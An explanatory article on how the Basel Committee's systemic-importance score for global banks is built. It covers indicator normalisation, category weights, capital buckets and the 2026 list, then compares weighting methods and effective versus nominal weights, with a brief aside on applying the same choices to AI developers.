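# Weights and aggregation in systemic-importance scores: from global banks to AI developers

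## How does the Basel score turn bank data into one number?

A global systemically important bank (G-SIB) is a bank whose failure would seriously harm the world financial system. Every November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a group of financial authorities from the major economies, publishes a list of G-SIBs, and national regulators require them to hold more capital than ordinary banks. The list is based on a score designed by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of central banks and supervisors that agrees minimum standards for banks worldwide. The Committee collects thirteen figures for each large bank, including its total exposures, its cross-border claims and the value of the payments it handles, and combines them into one number.

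The Basel score is a composite score, which means it combines several indicators that have no common unit. An indicator is one measured quantity, such as a bank's cross-border claims. A category is a group of indicators that share a weight, and the Basel score has five. Anyone who builds a composite score has to decide how much each part counts and how to combine the parts, and the data alone do not settle either one. A regulator ranking AI developers by the computing power behind their models, the number of people who use them and what the models can do would face the same decisions. Bank supervisors have been making them for banks since the FSB's first list in 2011.

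### Impact of failure and probability of failure

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, chapter SCO40 of its rulebook, sets out the method and the reasons for it. It starts from the problem that a big bank looking only to its own profit takes too little account of the damage its collapse would do to others. If creditors also expect a government rescue, they have less reason to watch the bank closely, which gives it more room to take risks.

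The Committee ranks banks by how much their failure would harm the financial system, not by how likely they are to fail. A small, reckless bank therefore scores lower than a large, well-run one. Lenders make the same distinction when they separate loss given default from probability of default.

The score measures how much harm a bank's failure would do and leaves out how likely failure is, because regulators use the score to decide how far to reduce that likelihood. Expected harm is probability multiplied by impact. Suppose a giant bank's failure would cost the world economy €1,000 billion, a mid-sized bank's failure would cost €100 billion, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. The giant's expected harm is €10 billion a year and the mid-sized bank's is €1 billion. To bring the giant down to €1 billion, a regulator has to cut its chance of failure to 0.1 percent. The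 regulator can do this by requiring extra capital, since a bank funded with more of its shareholders' money can take bigger losses before it fails. Ordinary capital requirements already rise with the riskiness of a bank's assets, so a score that included riskiness would count it twice.

The Committee also argues that using many indicators captures many aspects of a bank's importance, is fairly simple, and is more robust than the available model-based measures. The chapter does not test the claim about robustness.

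### The weights and the formula

Each of the five categories represents a way one bank's failure can hurt others. Size matters because other banks cannot quickly take over the business of a very large bank, and its failure weakens confidence generally. Cross-border business spreads the damage and makes it harder for authorities to coordinate the winding-up. Interconnectedness covers the loans and debts between financial firms, which spread distress from one firm to another. Substitutability covers services that customers would struggle to replace, such as payments. Complexity makes a failed bank slower and more expensive to wind up.

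The nominal weight of a category is the weight written in the rule, and for all five it is 20 percent. These are the weights in SCO40 in the version effective since January 2021:

| Category (nominal weight) | Indicators | Nominal weight of each indicator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size (20%) | Total exposures | 20% |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity (20%) | Cross-jurisdictional claims; cross-jurisdictional liabilities | 10% |
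| Interconnectedness (20%) | Securities outstanding; intra-financial system assets; intra-financial system liabilities | 6.67% |
| Substitutability / financial institution infrastructure (20%) | Payments activity; assets under custody | 6.67% |
| | Trading volume; underwritten transactions in debt and equity markets | 3.33% |
| Complexity (20%) | Level 3 assets; trading and available-for-sale securities; notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives | 6.67% |

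Assets under custody are securities that a bank holds for its clients. The notional amount of a derivative is the face value used to calculate what the two parties owe each other, and it is usually far larger than the sums they pay. Level 3 assets have no observable market price, so a bank values them with its own models. Indicators in the same category have equal weight, except that underwriting and trading volume split one share because the Committee sees both as part of market liquidity, underwriting for new securities and trading volume for existing ones.

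Nobody can sensibly add a bank's Level 3 assets to its yearly payments as they stand, because the payments would swamp everything else. The indicators first need normalisation, which means putting them on a common scale. The Committee divides each bank's amount by the total for all banks in its sample and multiplies by 10,000. The result is the bank's share in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures gets 300 points for size. The Committee then averages the indicator scores within each category, averages the five category scores, and rounds to the nearest whole point. In one line:

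**score of bank *i* = 10,000 × Σₖ wₖ × (xᵢₖ ÷ Σⱼ xⱼₖ)**

Here xᵢₖ is bank *i*'s amount for indicator *k*, wₖ is that indicator's nominal weight from the table, and the sum over *j* covers every bank in the sample. The only exception to this formula is a 500-point cap on the substitutability category. Without the cap and the rounding, the score is a weighted average of thirteen market shares.

The sample consists of the 75 largest banks in the world by total exposures, any bank on the previous year's list, and banks that national supervisors add. For end-2024 it included about 80 banks. The banks' shares sum to 100 percent, so their scores sum to roughly 10,000 and average about 125.

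Every score is a share, so it depends on what other banks do. The sample's total exposures grew from €66,313 billion at end-2013 to €112,282 billion at end-2024, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page, partly because the measure now includes insurance subsidiaries. A bank whose exposures stayed at €2,000 billion would have seen its size score fall from 302 to 178. If every bank had doubled in size, no score would have changed, although each failure would presumably have done more damage. Because the Committee converts year-end amounts into euros at the 31 December rate, a strong dollar on that day also raises the shares of American banks.

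### One bank worked through

Take an invented bank and set its figures against the Committee's real sample totals for end-2024. All amounts are in billions of euros.

| Indicator | Invented bank | Sample total | Indicator score | Category score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total exposures | 2,000 | 112,282 | 178.1 | **178.1** (size) |
| Cross-jurisdictional claims | 700 | 26,525 | 263.9 | **246.7** (cross-jurisdictional activity) |
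| Cross-jurisdictional liabilities | 500 | 21,778 | 229.6 | |
| Intra-financial system assets | 250 | 11,305 | 221.1 | **183.2** (interconnectedness) |
| Intra-financial system liabilities | 200 | 11,117 | 179.9 | |
| Securities outstanding | 300 | 20,204 | 148.5 | |
| Assets under custody | 3,000 | 227,864 | 131.7 | **163.5** (substitutability) |
| Payments activity | 60,000 | 3,448,906 | 174.0 | |
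| Underwritten transactions | 200 | 9,105 | 219.7 | |
| Trading volume | 1.5% of each total | 242,670 (fixed income); 250,876 (equities and other) | 150.0 | |
| Over-the-counter derivatives | 15,000 | 715,872 | 209.5 | **248.0** (complexity) |
| Level 3 assets | 20 | 756 | 264.6 | |
| Trading and available-for-sale securities | 120 | 4,445 | 270.0 | |

In the substitutability score, custody and payments each have a weight of one third, and underwriting and trading volume each have a weight of one sixth, which gives 163.5. The other four category scores are simple averages of their indicators. The five category scores add up to 1,019.5, and dividing by five gives 203.9, which rounds to a final score of 204.

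The sample totals affect how much each euro of a given kind of business adds to a bank's score. With everything else unchanged, this bank could raise its score from 204 to 230 by adding about €31 billion of Level 3 assets or nearly €1,500 billion of total exposures. The whole sample holds only €756 billion of Level 3 assets, so even a modest purchase is a relatively large share of them.

### From score to capital

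A bank becomes a G-SIB when its score reaches the cut-off of 130 points, slightly above the sample average. Above the cut-off, the Committee divides the scale into buckets 100 points wide, which determine how much extra capital a bank must hold. It fixed the cut-off and the buckets at end-2012 and has kept them since. The extra capital is Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), essentially shareholders' money, and regulators express it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

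With 204 points, the invented bank falls in bucket 1, which runs from 130 to 229 and carries a surcharge of 1 percent. If its risk-weighted assets were €800 billion, it would need €8 billion of extra CET1. At 230 points the surcharge would be 1.5 percent, or €12 billion. Moving from 229 to 230 points therefore adds €4 billion to the requirement, while moving from 130 to 229 adds nothing. This gives a bank just above a threshold a strong reason to shed a little business before the reporting date, while a bank in the middle of a bucket has almost none.

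The Committee wanted even the highest-scoring banks to have an incentive not to become more systemically important. If a bank outgrows the highest occupied buckets, the Committee adds buckets of the same width with higher surcharges. Bucket 5, with a surcharge of 3.5 percent, is currently empty and serves as a deterrent.

### Supervisory judgement

Supervisors can use their judgment to put a bank on the list even if it scores below 130, or to place it in a different bucket from the one its score implies. The Committee expects such cases to be exceptional and rare. Supervisors must base their argument on the impact of the bank's failure, not on how risky the bank is or how good its home country's arrangements for winding up banks are. They must support it with documented, verifiable information, which can include ancillary indicators that do not enter the score and facts that are hard to quantify,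 such as a major restructuring.

A challenge is admissible only if it would materially change the bank's treatment, for instance its capital requirement. A home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its own bank's requirement than to raise it, while authorities from other countries need a stronger case to raise the bank's requirement than to lower it. The Committee justifies this asymmetry by its role in setting minimum standards. The asymmetry also makes it harder for authorities to favour a national champion or burden a foreign rival. The Committee sends its recommendations to the FSB, which makes the final decision together with national authorities.

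### The 2026 list

The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026. The 29 banks are the same as in 2025 and 2024.

| Bucket | Score | Extra CET1 | Banks on the 2026 list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JP Morgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
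| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, BNY Mellon, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reported that only two banks changed bucket. BNP Paribas rose from bucket 2 to 3, and Mitsubishi UFJ fell from 2 to 1. The year before, Bank of America and ICBC moved up and Deutsche Bank moved down (FSB, 2025). In both years, the FSB attributed the moves largely to the complexity of the banks' business.

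A change of bucket does not always change the capital a bank must hold, and when it does, increases and cuts follow different timetables. BNP Paribas has until 1 January 2028 to meet its higher surcharge, whereas a cut applies at once unless the national authority delays it. Mitsubishi UFJ may get no cut because Japan also scores its banks for domestic importance and applies whichever surcharge is higher, and the bank's domestic surcharge is still 1.5 percent, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *三菱UFJ、G-SIBの区分が2から1に下がる FSBが2026年のリストを公表* (2026). US regulators also use a second scoring method of their own, and six American banks face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel rules, according to Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*. National authorities can make these choices because the Committee's decisions have no legal force.

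The cut-off matters more than the buckets in one respect, because every bank on the list, whatever its bucket, must hold enough debt that can absorb losses if it fails, keep a plan for winding itself up, and meet stricter expectations for risk management and data. A bank that drops from 230 points to 229 lowers its capital requirement by at most half a percentage point, but one that drops from 130 to 129 can leave the regime entirely, unless supervisors keep it in.

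The method is under revision. On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window dressing, the practice of shrinking a balance sheet around the reporting date to lower the score. In its March 2024 consultation it had considered requiring banks to report averages of frequent readings for every indicator that measures a stock. Alongside the amendments it opened a wider consultation on its review of the scoring methodology.

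## Why does each category count for 20 percent, and what else could the weights be?

The Basel rulebook gives reasons for using many indicators but none for weighting each category at 20 percent. Of the three advantages the Basel Committee claims for its approach, breadth, simplicity and robustness, only simplicity is a reason for equal weights. A score with weights of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent would cover just as many aspects of a bank's importance and depend just as little on models or share prices.

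Simplicity matters in a rule that sets capital requirements, and a plain average is much easier to check than weights from a statistical model would be. The Committee publishes the sample totals, the cut-off and the banks' figures so that a bank can work out how a given deal would change its score. Outsiders can check the arithmetic too. In *Everything you always wanted to know about systemic importance*, three economists at the Bank of Italy, Alessandri, Masciantonio and Zaghini, rebuilt the score for the world's 100 largest banks for each year from 2007 to 2012, using public data and no supervisory judgement. They did so partly because the Committee had not yet published the scores and other details that outsiders needed to reproduce the official list.

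Equal weights also help the Committee avoid negotiating over the weights. Its members supervise the banks being scored, and shifting weight from complexity to cross-border activity, for example, would raise requirements for some countries' banks and lower them for others. The Committee does not give this as a reason, but it may help explain why each category's weight is 20 percent now, as it was in the first version of the method in 2011, although the Committee reviews the method every three years.

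### No evidence fixes the numbers

Critics who call the weights arbitrary most often mean that nobody derived them from data. Busch, Cappelletti and colleagues (2021), staff of the European Central Bank (ECB), write in *How useful is market information for the identification of G-SIBs?* that the scheme has "little empirical underpinning" and relies on expert judgement. They report that two Federal Reserve economists, Passmore and von Hafften (2017), found it difficult to name a strong argument for the weights other than simplicity in *Are Basel's Capital Surcharges for Global Systemically Important Banks Too Small?*

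Passmore and von Hafften tested replacement weights fitted to market data, but left them out of the version they published in a journal in 2019. Their main analysis keeps the Basel weights and lowers the cut-off to allow for error in the score, which they call a "somewhat fallible assessment of systemic importance". They estimate the size of the error from market valuations and lower the cut-off from 130 points to 52, the level at which they are 95 percent confident that every G-SIB is included. That step alone would give banks between 52 and 129 points a surcharge of 1.25 percent. A regulator who distrusts the weights can therefore lower the cut-off instead of looking for better weights, but this would require extra capital from some banks that may not need it.

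More research would not easily supply the missing evidence. Equal category weights imply that accounting for 1 percent of the sample's total exposures makes a bank's failure worse by the same amount as accounting for 1 percent of the sample's cross-border claims and liabilities. To test this, researchers would have to measure the damage from many large bank failures. Busch and colleagues point out that a bank's systemic footprint can be observed only after the bank defaults, and that even then it is hard to separate from other events. Lehman Brothers, for example, failed during a wider crisis in which governments rescued other banks.

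The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to any other weights a panel of experts might choose. It is a reason to be suspicious of small differences in score, but not yet a reason to prefer a weight of 30 percent to one of 20 percent.

### Choosing the categories already sets weights

Anything the Committee leaves out of the score has an implicit weight of zero. One example is short-term wholesale funding, which banks borrow from professional lenders who may refuse to renew the loans in a panic. The Basel score omits it, but in the United States it has its own category. Under the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a bank first computes a score with the five Basel categories. If that score reaches 130 points, the bank computes a second score in which short-term wholesale funding replaces substitutability, and the larger of the two resulting surcharges applies.

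Passmore and von Hafften also fault the Basel method for neglecting short-term funding, but in their model such funding raises the probability of failure. If that were its only effect, it would not belong in a score that measures the impact of failure. It may still belong there, because a failing bank that loses its funding overnight has to sell assets fast, which pushes down prices for everyone else. Someone has to decide whether the score should capture the probability of failure or its impact before data can show whether short-term funding deserves a weight of 20 percent or nothing.

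Banks disagree about how the Federal Reserve should score short-term funding. The Fed currently divides a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. In March 2026 it proposed using the dollar amount instead and resetting the multiplier so that the category again supplies about 20 percent of the points in the second score, the share it had intended. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about dropping the division by risk-weighted assets, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported dropping it. The division helps banks with a lot of risk-weighted assets, such as big lenders, which probably explains the disagreement. The rule was not yet final at the start of December, when EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Fed was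 preparing to complete it.

The same thing happens among the indicators within a category. In the 2011 version of the Basel method, substitutability had three indicators, each weighted 6.67 percent. When the Committee later added trading volume, it took the weight from underwriting, which fell to 3.33 percent, although nobody had found that underwriting did only half as much harm as before.

What counts as equal weighting depends on how the indicators are grouped. If the Committee had ignored the categories and weighted all thirteen indicators equally, each would have counted for 7.7 percent. Size, which has one indicator, would have dropped from 20 percent to 7.7, and substitutability, which has four, would have risen to 30.8. The invented bank from the previous section would score almost the same, 203 instead of 204, because its business is spread evenly. A bank that scored high on size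 and low on the other indicators would lose a good part of its score.

Schemes for domestic banks, which rank banks by their importance to a single country, show how much the weights depend on the number of categories. The Central Bank of Bahrain, or CBB (2018), uses the Basel list without cross-jurisdictional activity and gives each of the four remaining categories 25 percent. An EU score that compares banks with others in their own member state also has four categories at 25 percent each, but the categories differ. It moves cross-border claims and liabilities into the complexity category, adds a category for deposits, loans and domestic payments, and leaves out custody and underwriting. In both schemes, size counts for 25 percent instead of 20 because there are four categories instead of five.

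| Nominal weight, in percent | Banks worldwide (Basel) | Banks in Bahrain | Banks in an EU member state | Global insurers, 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 20 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Interconnectedness | 20 | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| Substitutability | 20 | 25 | none | 5 |
| Complexity | 20 | 25 | 25 (two thirds of it cross-border) | none |
| Cross-border or global activity | 20 | none | within complexity | 5 |
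| Deposits, loans and domestic payments | none | none | 25 | none |
| Non-traditional and non-insurance activities | none | none | none | 45 |

### The insurers' unequal weights

The last column of the table comes from the only international scheme of this kind that gave up equal category weights. In July 2013 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS 2013) published a method for identifying global systemically important insurers. It borrowed the Basel score's structure of five categories with equally weighted indicators inside each. Non-traditional and non-insurance activities, such as derivatives trading or annuities with guaranteed minimum payouts, got 45 percent of the weight, interconnectedness got 40, and size, substitutability and global activity got 5 each.

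The supervisors chose these weights because they thought traditional insurance was unlikely to cause or amplify a systemic crisis. As ThinkAdvisor's *IAIS Releases 18-Point Assessment Methodology for ID'ing G-SIIs* (2012) summarised the reasoning when the proposal came out, an insurer can normally run off its obligations over many years, whereas obligations from other financial business may fall due quickly, and insurers can have strong ties to banks. This explains why the two categories should outrank the rest, but the exact percentages, such as 45 rather than 55, were a matter of judgement. The IAIS said only that it had reviewed various scenarios.

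Two official bodies give size very different weights. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Identifying Global Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2014) compares their schemes in a table. A bank's total exposures count for 20 percent, while an insurer's total assets and total revenues count for 2.5 percent each. The table also includes draft criteria for finance companies, market intermediaries and investment funds, which list indicators without weights, so supervisors would have had to weigh them case by case.

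Some insurers thought that even 5 percent was too much. Insurance Europe, the industry's European lobby, questioned in its *Comments on IAIS proposed methodology for identifying systemically risky insurers* whether size and global activity should be in the score at all, because it thought they make an insurer more stable. On that view, a larger insurer spreads its risks over more policies and countries, so the correct weight would be zero or even negative. The lobby had an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection is a real one, and it shows that people can disagree about a weight's sign as well as its amount. Some of the confusion may also come from mixing up how likely an insurer is to fail with how much harm its failure would do. Diversification makes failure less likely but is little guide to the harm.

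The IAIS initially put off a decision on the big reinsurers (firms that insure insurers) because interconnectedness and substitutability were harder to judge for them than for ordinary insurers. It issued an updated method in June 2016 and expected the next version to take effect in 2019, according to Mondaq's *International insurance body announces new standards for identifying globally important insurers*. Instead, in November 2019, it adopted a framework for monitoring risky activities across the whole insurance sector. The FSB suspended its list of global insurers from 2020 and abandoned it in December 2022. These decisions rejected ranking individual insurers, so they are weak evidence for or against the 45 and 40 percent weights.

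### Overlapping categories count size more than once

Another complaint about the Basel weights is that the five categories partly measure the same thing. A big bank tends to have more loans to other financial firms, more derivatives and more business abroad. Busch and colleagues computed the correlations between the category scores of large listed banks for 2014 to 2018. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

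| | Size | Interconnectedness | Substitutability | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interconnectedness | 0.86 | | | |
| Substitutability | 0.49 | 0.67 | | |
| Complexity | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.68 | |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The highest correlation is 0.86, between size and interconnectedness. This means a straight-line relationship with one score accounts for 74 percent (0.86 squared) of the variation in the other. When the researchers left out three large Chinese banks whose share prices behaved oddly in their tests, the correlation rose to 0.89.

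If the invented bank raises its total exposures by 10 percent and its other twelve indicators stay the same, its score goes up by about 4 points. If it instead grows by 10 percent in every line of business, as it would if it absorbed a small copy of itself, all five category scores rise by 10 percent and the total goes up by about 20 points. The nominal weight of 20 percent for size describes the first kind of growth, but real banks mostly grow in a way closer to the second. Correlations alone are not enough to work out how much each category really counts, which is its effective weight.

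On the Committee's account, size and interconnectedness do harm in different ways, and both can do damage in the same failure, even though the same banks tend to have both. Including both would be double counting only if interconnectedness mattered merely as a sign of size, and correlations between banks' figures cannot show whether that is so. The categories also overlap only partly. Size accounts for only 24 percent of the variation in substitutability, which is how custody banks with modest balance sheets can end up on the list.

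### The OECD's advice on equal weights

Compilers of country rankings faced these problems long before bank supervisors did. Their standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It has ten steps: develop a theoretical framework, select variables, fill in missing data, study the correlations among variables, normalise them, weight and combine them, test the result's robustness, return to the details behind the total, link the score to other variables, and decide how to present it. Weighting comes after the study of correlations so that the builder knows which variables overlap. The Basel rulebook gives a reason for each category, a normalisation method and a set of weights, but no correlations or robustness tests.

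The OECD notes that most composite indicators use equal weights. It warns that equal weighting is still weighting, because it implies a judgement that all the parts are worth the same, and that it can disguise the lack of a statistical or empirical basis, for instance where nobody knows the causal relationships well enough or where the people involved cannot agree on an alternative. Both conditions hold for the Basel score.

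The handbook also covers overlap between variables. If two variables with weights w₁ and w₂ measure the same thing, that thing has a weight of w₁ + w₂ in the total. A builder can drop one of the two or reduce both weights. But the OECD advises against doing this mechanically, since different measures of one broad subject will almost always correlate to some degree. Its example is a score for how ready firms are for electronic business, in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. Depending on what the score is for, a builder could treat this as redundancy and cut the weights, or treat going online and running a website as separate achievements and leave the weights alone. Almost the same choice arises for size and interconnectedness, which have a correlation of 0.86.

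### Weights from the data

The handbook describes several methods for setting weights and applies them to the Technology Achievement Index, a country ranking with eight indicators. Some of these methods derive the weights from the data, and the best known of them is principal components analysis. It finds the weighted combination of indicators that varies most across the sample, then the one that varies most among all combinations uncorrelated with the first, and so on. An indicator's loading is its correlation with one of these components. In the OECD's method, the index builder keeps the few components that account for most of the variation and makes each indicator's weight proportional to its squared loading.

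The correlations in the table above are enough to try this method on the five Basel categories. Only one component passes the usual test for keeping it, and it accounts for 72 percent of the variation. The method then gives about 25 percent to interconnectedness, 22 to complexity, 20 to size, and 16.5 each to substitutability and cross-jurisdictional activity. These weights are close to equal, which may reassure the Committee, but they don't measure harm. Interconnectedness gets the most weight because it is the most strongly correlated with the other four categories, while substitutability gets less because its correlations with them are weaker. If one bank handled half the world's payments and was ordinary in every other respect, this method would give little weight to its payments business.

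A small change in the procedure gives a very different picture. Following Passmore and von Hafften, Busch and colleagues first removed from each indicator the part that total exposures could predict. They then ran a factor analysis, a close relative of principal components analysis, on what remained, this time without the three Chinese banks. Three groups of indicators emerged:

- underwriting and over-the-counter derivatives, with loadings of 0.85 and 0.82
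- cross-jurisdictional claims and liabilities, both with loadings of 0.95
- payments and assets under custody, with loadings of 0.84 and 0.88

All three indicators of interconnectedness fell below the threshold of 0.7 and dropped out, as did Level 3 assets and trading securities. Interconnectedness therefore gets the largest weight in one version of the method and none in the other. The analysis also groups underwriting with derivatives, whereas the Committee groups it with custody and payments. Such weights would measure importance only if the dimension on which banks differ most were also the one on which their failures do the most harm, and nothing in the calculation ensures this. The OECD itself cautions that these weights correct for overlapping information and do not measure an indicator's theoretical importance.

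Another method, the unobserved components model, treats every indicator as a noisy measurement of one hidden quantity and gives more weight to the indicators with less noise. This makes sense if all the indicators measure the same thing and their errors are independent. It fits the Basel categories poorly because the Committee chose them as separate ways a bank's failure can do harm, so a low score on payments is not evidence that a high score on derivatives is wrong.

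The handbook has no separate heading for regression among its weighting methods, though economists usually try it first. The analyst picks an outside measure of the thing the score should capture, estimates how well each indicator predicts it, and turns the coefficients into weights. The weights are only as good as the outside measure, and anyone who had a fully satisfactory measure of the harm done by a failure could use it directly instead of the score. Correlation between indicators also makes the weights less stable. When two predictors have a correlation of 0.86, the variance of each estimated coefficient is nearly four times what it would be if they were unrelated, so the weights can change a good deal from one sample to the next. Economists who fit the Basel weights to market data run into both problems.

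The benefit-of-the-doubt approach gives each country the weights that make its own score as high as possible, provided that no country would score above 1 with the same weights. It comes from data envelopment analysis, a technique for comparing the efficiency of organisations. The usual justification is that countries do well at what they care about, so their strengths reveal their priorities. This reasoning fails for banks, because a large derivatives book does not show that derivatives matter more to the financial system. The approach can still show the range of possible scores. If all the weight could go to a single category, the invented bank's score could be as low as 164 (substitutability), which would put it in bucket 1, or as high as 248 (complexity), which would put it in bucket 2.

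### Weights from people

The remaining methods rely on people's judgment. Under budget allocation, each expert distributes a fixed number of points, say 100, over the indicators, and the builder averages the results. The method is quick and easy to explain, and it works for up to about ten or twelve indicators. But the experts have to know how much harm each channel does, which nobody has measured. The OECD also warns that experts may give points to whatever they think the authorities have neglected. An expert who believes that regulators have ignored Level 3 assets will give them many points, and the weight will then measure urgency instead of importance.

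In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare two items at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (overwhelmingly more important). Suppose a supervisor judges interconnectedness to be twice as important as size, and size twice as important as substitutability. To be consistent, the supervisor must judge interconnectedness to be four times as important as substitutability, and the weights are then 57, 29 and 14 percent. People are seldom so consistent. If the supervisor rates that last comparison 9 instead of 4, the method finds the weights that best fit all three answers, here 65, 25 and 10 percent, and measures how inconsistent the answers are. The inconsistency in this example is small enough to pass the usual test. The method is good at detecting inconsistent judgements, but consistent judgements can still be wrong.

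Either method has a further problem if it asks experts how important "size" is, because they may judge size in general. In the Basel formula, a weight applies to a bank's share of the sample's total, so the experts need to compare the importance of 1 percent of the world's exposures with that of 1 percent of its payments.

Conjoint analysis infers weights from how people choose between or rank complete cases, so nobody has to state weights in the abstract. For banks, researchers might show supervisors pairs of invented banks, each with figures for all five categories, ask whose failure would be worse, and estimate statistically which weights would explain the answers. This seems closer to what supervisors know, since they deal with whole banks rather than categories. The method needs many respondents, or many answers from each, and the analyst has to assume in advance the form of the rule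 behind the choices. If supervisors think size is dangerous only in combination with complexity, a model that adds up the categories will produce weights that misrepresent their views.

The handbook also allows weights to be based on public opinion polls. These could hardly work here because few people have a view on intra-financial system liabilities, though they can say how worried they are about pollution.

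Later reviews have classified these methods, but none has found a best one. Decancq and Lugo (2013), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Wellbeing*, divide them into data-driven methods, normative methods that rest on value judgements, and hybrids of the two. They object to purely data-driven weights on an old philosophical ground, that the distribution of the indicators cannot by itself establish how much each ought to count. Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues (2019), in *On the Methodological Framework of Composite Indices*, conclude that no weighting system is above criticism. They also list the reasons that people who build indices give for using equal weights: simplicity, the lack of a theory that would justify anything else, disagreement among decision makers, too little empirical knowledge, and a supposed objectivity. The Basel Committee can fairly claim the first four, at least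 for now, but it cannot claim objectivity, because the 20 percent depends on its decisions to use five categories and what to put in each.

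## Does an equal weight give each category equal influence?

The Basel Committee gives each of the five categories a weight of 20 percent, but this does not give them equal influence on the ranking. The weight sets how many points a bank gets for each percent of the sample's total it accounts for. How far a category separates one bank from another also depends on how unevenly the banks share it. If every bank handled the same amount of payments, every bank would get the same number of points for payments, and the category could not change the order of any two banks, whatever its weight. If a single bank handled nearly all payments, the category could put that bank at the top of the ranking.

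The Basel normalisation turns every amount into a share of the sample's total, so every category has the same mean score. It does not equalise the spread around that mean. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the mean, and its square is the variance.

### Five banks and two categories

This example uses five invented banks and a score with only two categories, size and assets under custody, each with a nominal weight of 50 percent. The shares are in percent.

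| Bank | Size share | Custody share | Average of shares | Standardised size | Standardised custody | Average after standardisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 24 | 5 | 14.5 | 1.41 | −0.60 | **0.41** |
| B | 22 | 5 | 13.5 | 0.71 | −0.60 | 0.05 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 15.0 | 0.00 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| D | 18 | 10 | 14.0 | −0.71 | −0.40 | −0.55 |
| E | 16 | 70 | **43.0** | −1.41 | 1.99 | 0.29 |

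Bank E is the smallest of the five, but averaging the shares gives it 43 points, while no other bank has more than 15. Custody also affects the order of the other four, putting C ahead of the larger A. The mean share is 20 in both categories, but the standard deviation is 2.8 for size and 25.1 for custody.

Standardisation removes this difference in spread by subtracting the category's mean from each share and dividing by the category's standard deviation. E's custody share is 50 points above the mean, or 1.99 standard deviations. A's size share is only 4 points above the mean, but that is 1.41 standard deviations because the banks differ so little in size. A now has the highest score, 0.41, and E is second with 0.29.

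Standardisation amounts to a change of weights, because dividing by the standard deviations makes one point of size share count almost nine times as much as one point of custody share. Weighting the raw shares 90 percent on size and 10 percent on custody would give the same ranking. E leads again at any custody weight above 11 percent, so A's lead is narrow.

### Share of the points and share of the variation

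The simpler of two ways to measure a category's effective weight is to take its share of all the points that the banks receive. In the example, size and custody each supply half of the points, which matches their nominal weights. If the score has no cap, a category's share of the points always equals its nominal weight for the sample as a whole, because the banks' shares in every category have the same total. The two can differ for individual banks, such as E, which gets 81 percent of its points from custody.

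The other measure is the category's share of the variation in final scores. The variance of a weighted sum splits exactly into one part for each category:

**share of variation due to category *k* = wₖ × Cov(xₖ, S) ÷ Var(S)**

Here wₖ is the nominal weight, xₖ the category score, S the final score, and Var(S) the variance of the final scores across banks. Cov(xₖ, S) is the covariance of xₖ and S, which is large when banks that score high in the category also have high final scores. In the example, the final scores have a variance of 132.5. Custody contributes 144 of this, or 109 percent, and size contributes −11.5, or −9 percent. Size's share is negative because the larger banks here do less custody business, so adding size to the score brings the final scores closer together. After standardisation, each category accounts for exactly half of the variation.

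Both measures matter for a capital rule because the points determine how close a bank comes to a fixed cut-off such as 130, and the variation determines how banks rank.

### What the banks' own figures show

Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon (2016), in *Transparent Systemic-Risk Scoring*, argue that the Basel score is biased because the categories whose scores vary most across banks dominate the result. They take the equal weights to mean that the Basel Committee wanted no category to count more than another.

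They first show the effect in a simulation with 75 banks and five unrelated categories. The categories have the same mean, but their standard deviations are in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5. Over 1,000 runs, the larger a category's standard deviation, the more closely the ranking by total score resembled the ranking by that category alone. The category with the largest standard deviation accounts for 45 percent of the variance in the total score and the one with the smallest for 2 percent, although each has a nominal weight of 20 percent.

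Real banks are less extreme. Benoit and colleagues collected published figures for 106 banks at the end of 2014, before the Committee added trading volume as an indicator. Assets under custody were the most uneven indicator, with a standard deviation of 283 points, compared with 91 for securities outstanding. One bank held more than 17 percent of the sample's assets under custody, and the median bank held 0.14 percent.

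The first three columns of figures below come from their paper. The last column comes from applying the formula above to their published standard deviations, correlations and bank scores.

| Category score, end-2014 | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest bank | Share of variation in final scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 97 | 100 | 421 | 17% |
| Interconnectedness | 99 | 96 | 482 | 17% |
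| Substitutability, with the 500-point cap | 86 | 124 | 500 | 19% |
| Complexity | 96 | 152 | 762 | 26% |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 95 | 135 | 771 | 21% |
| *Substitutability, if it had no cap* | *100* | *183* | *1,168* | *26%* |

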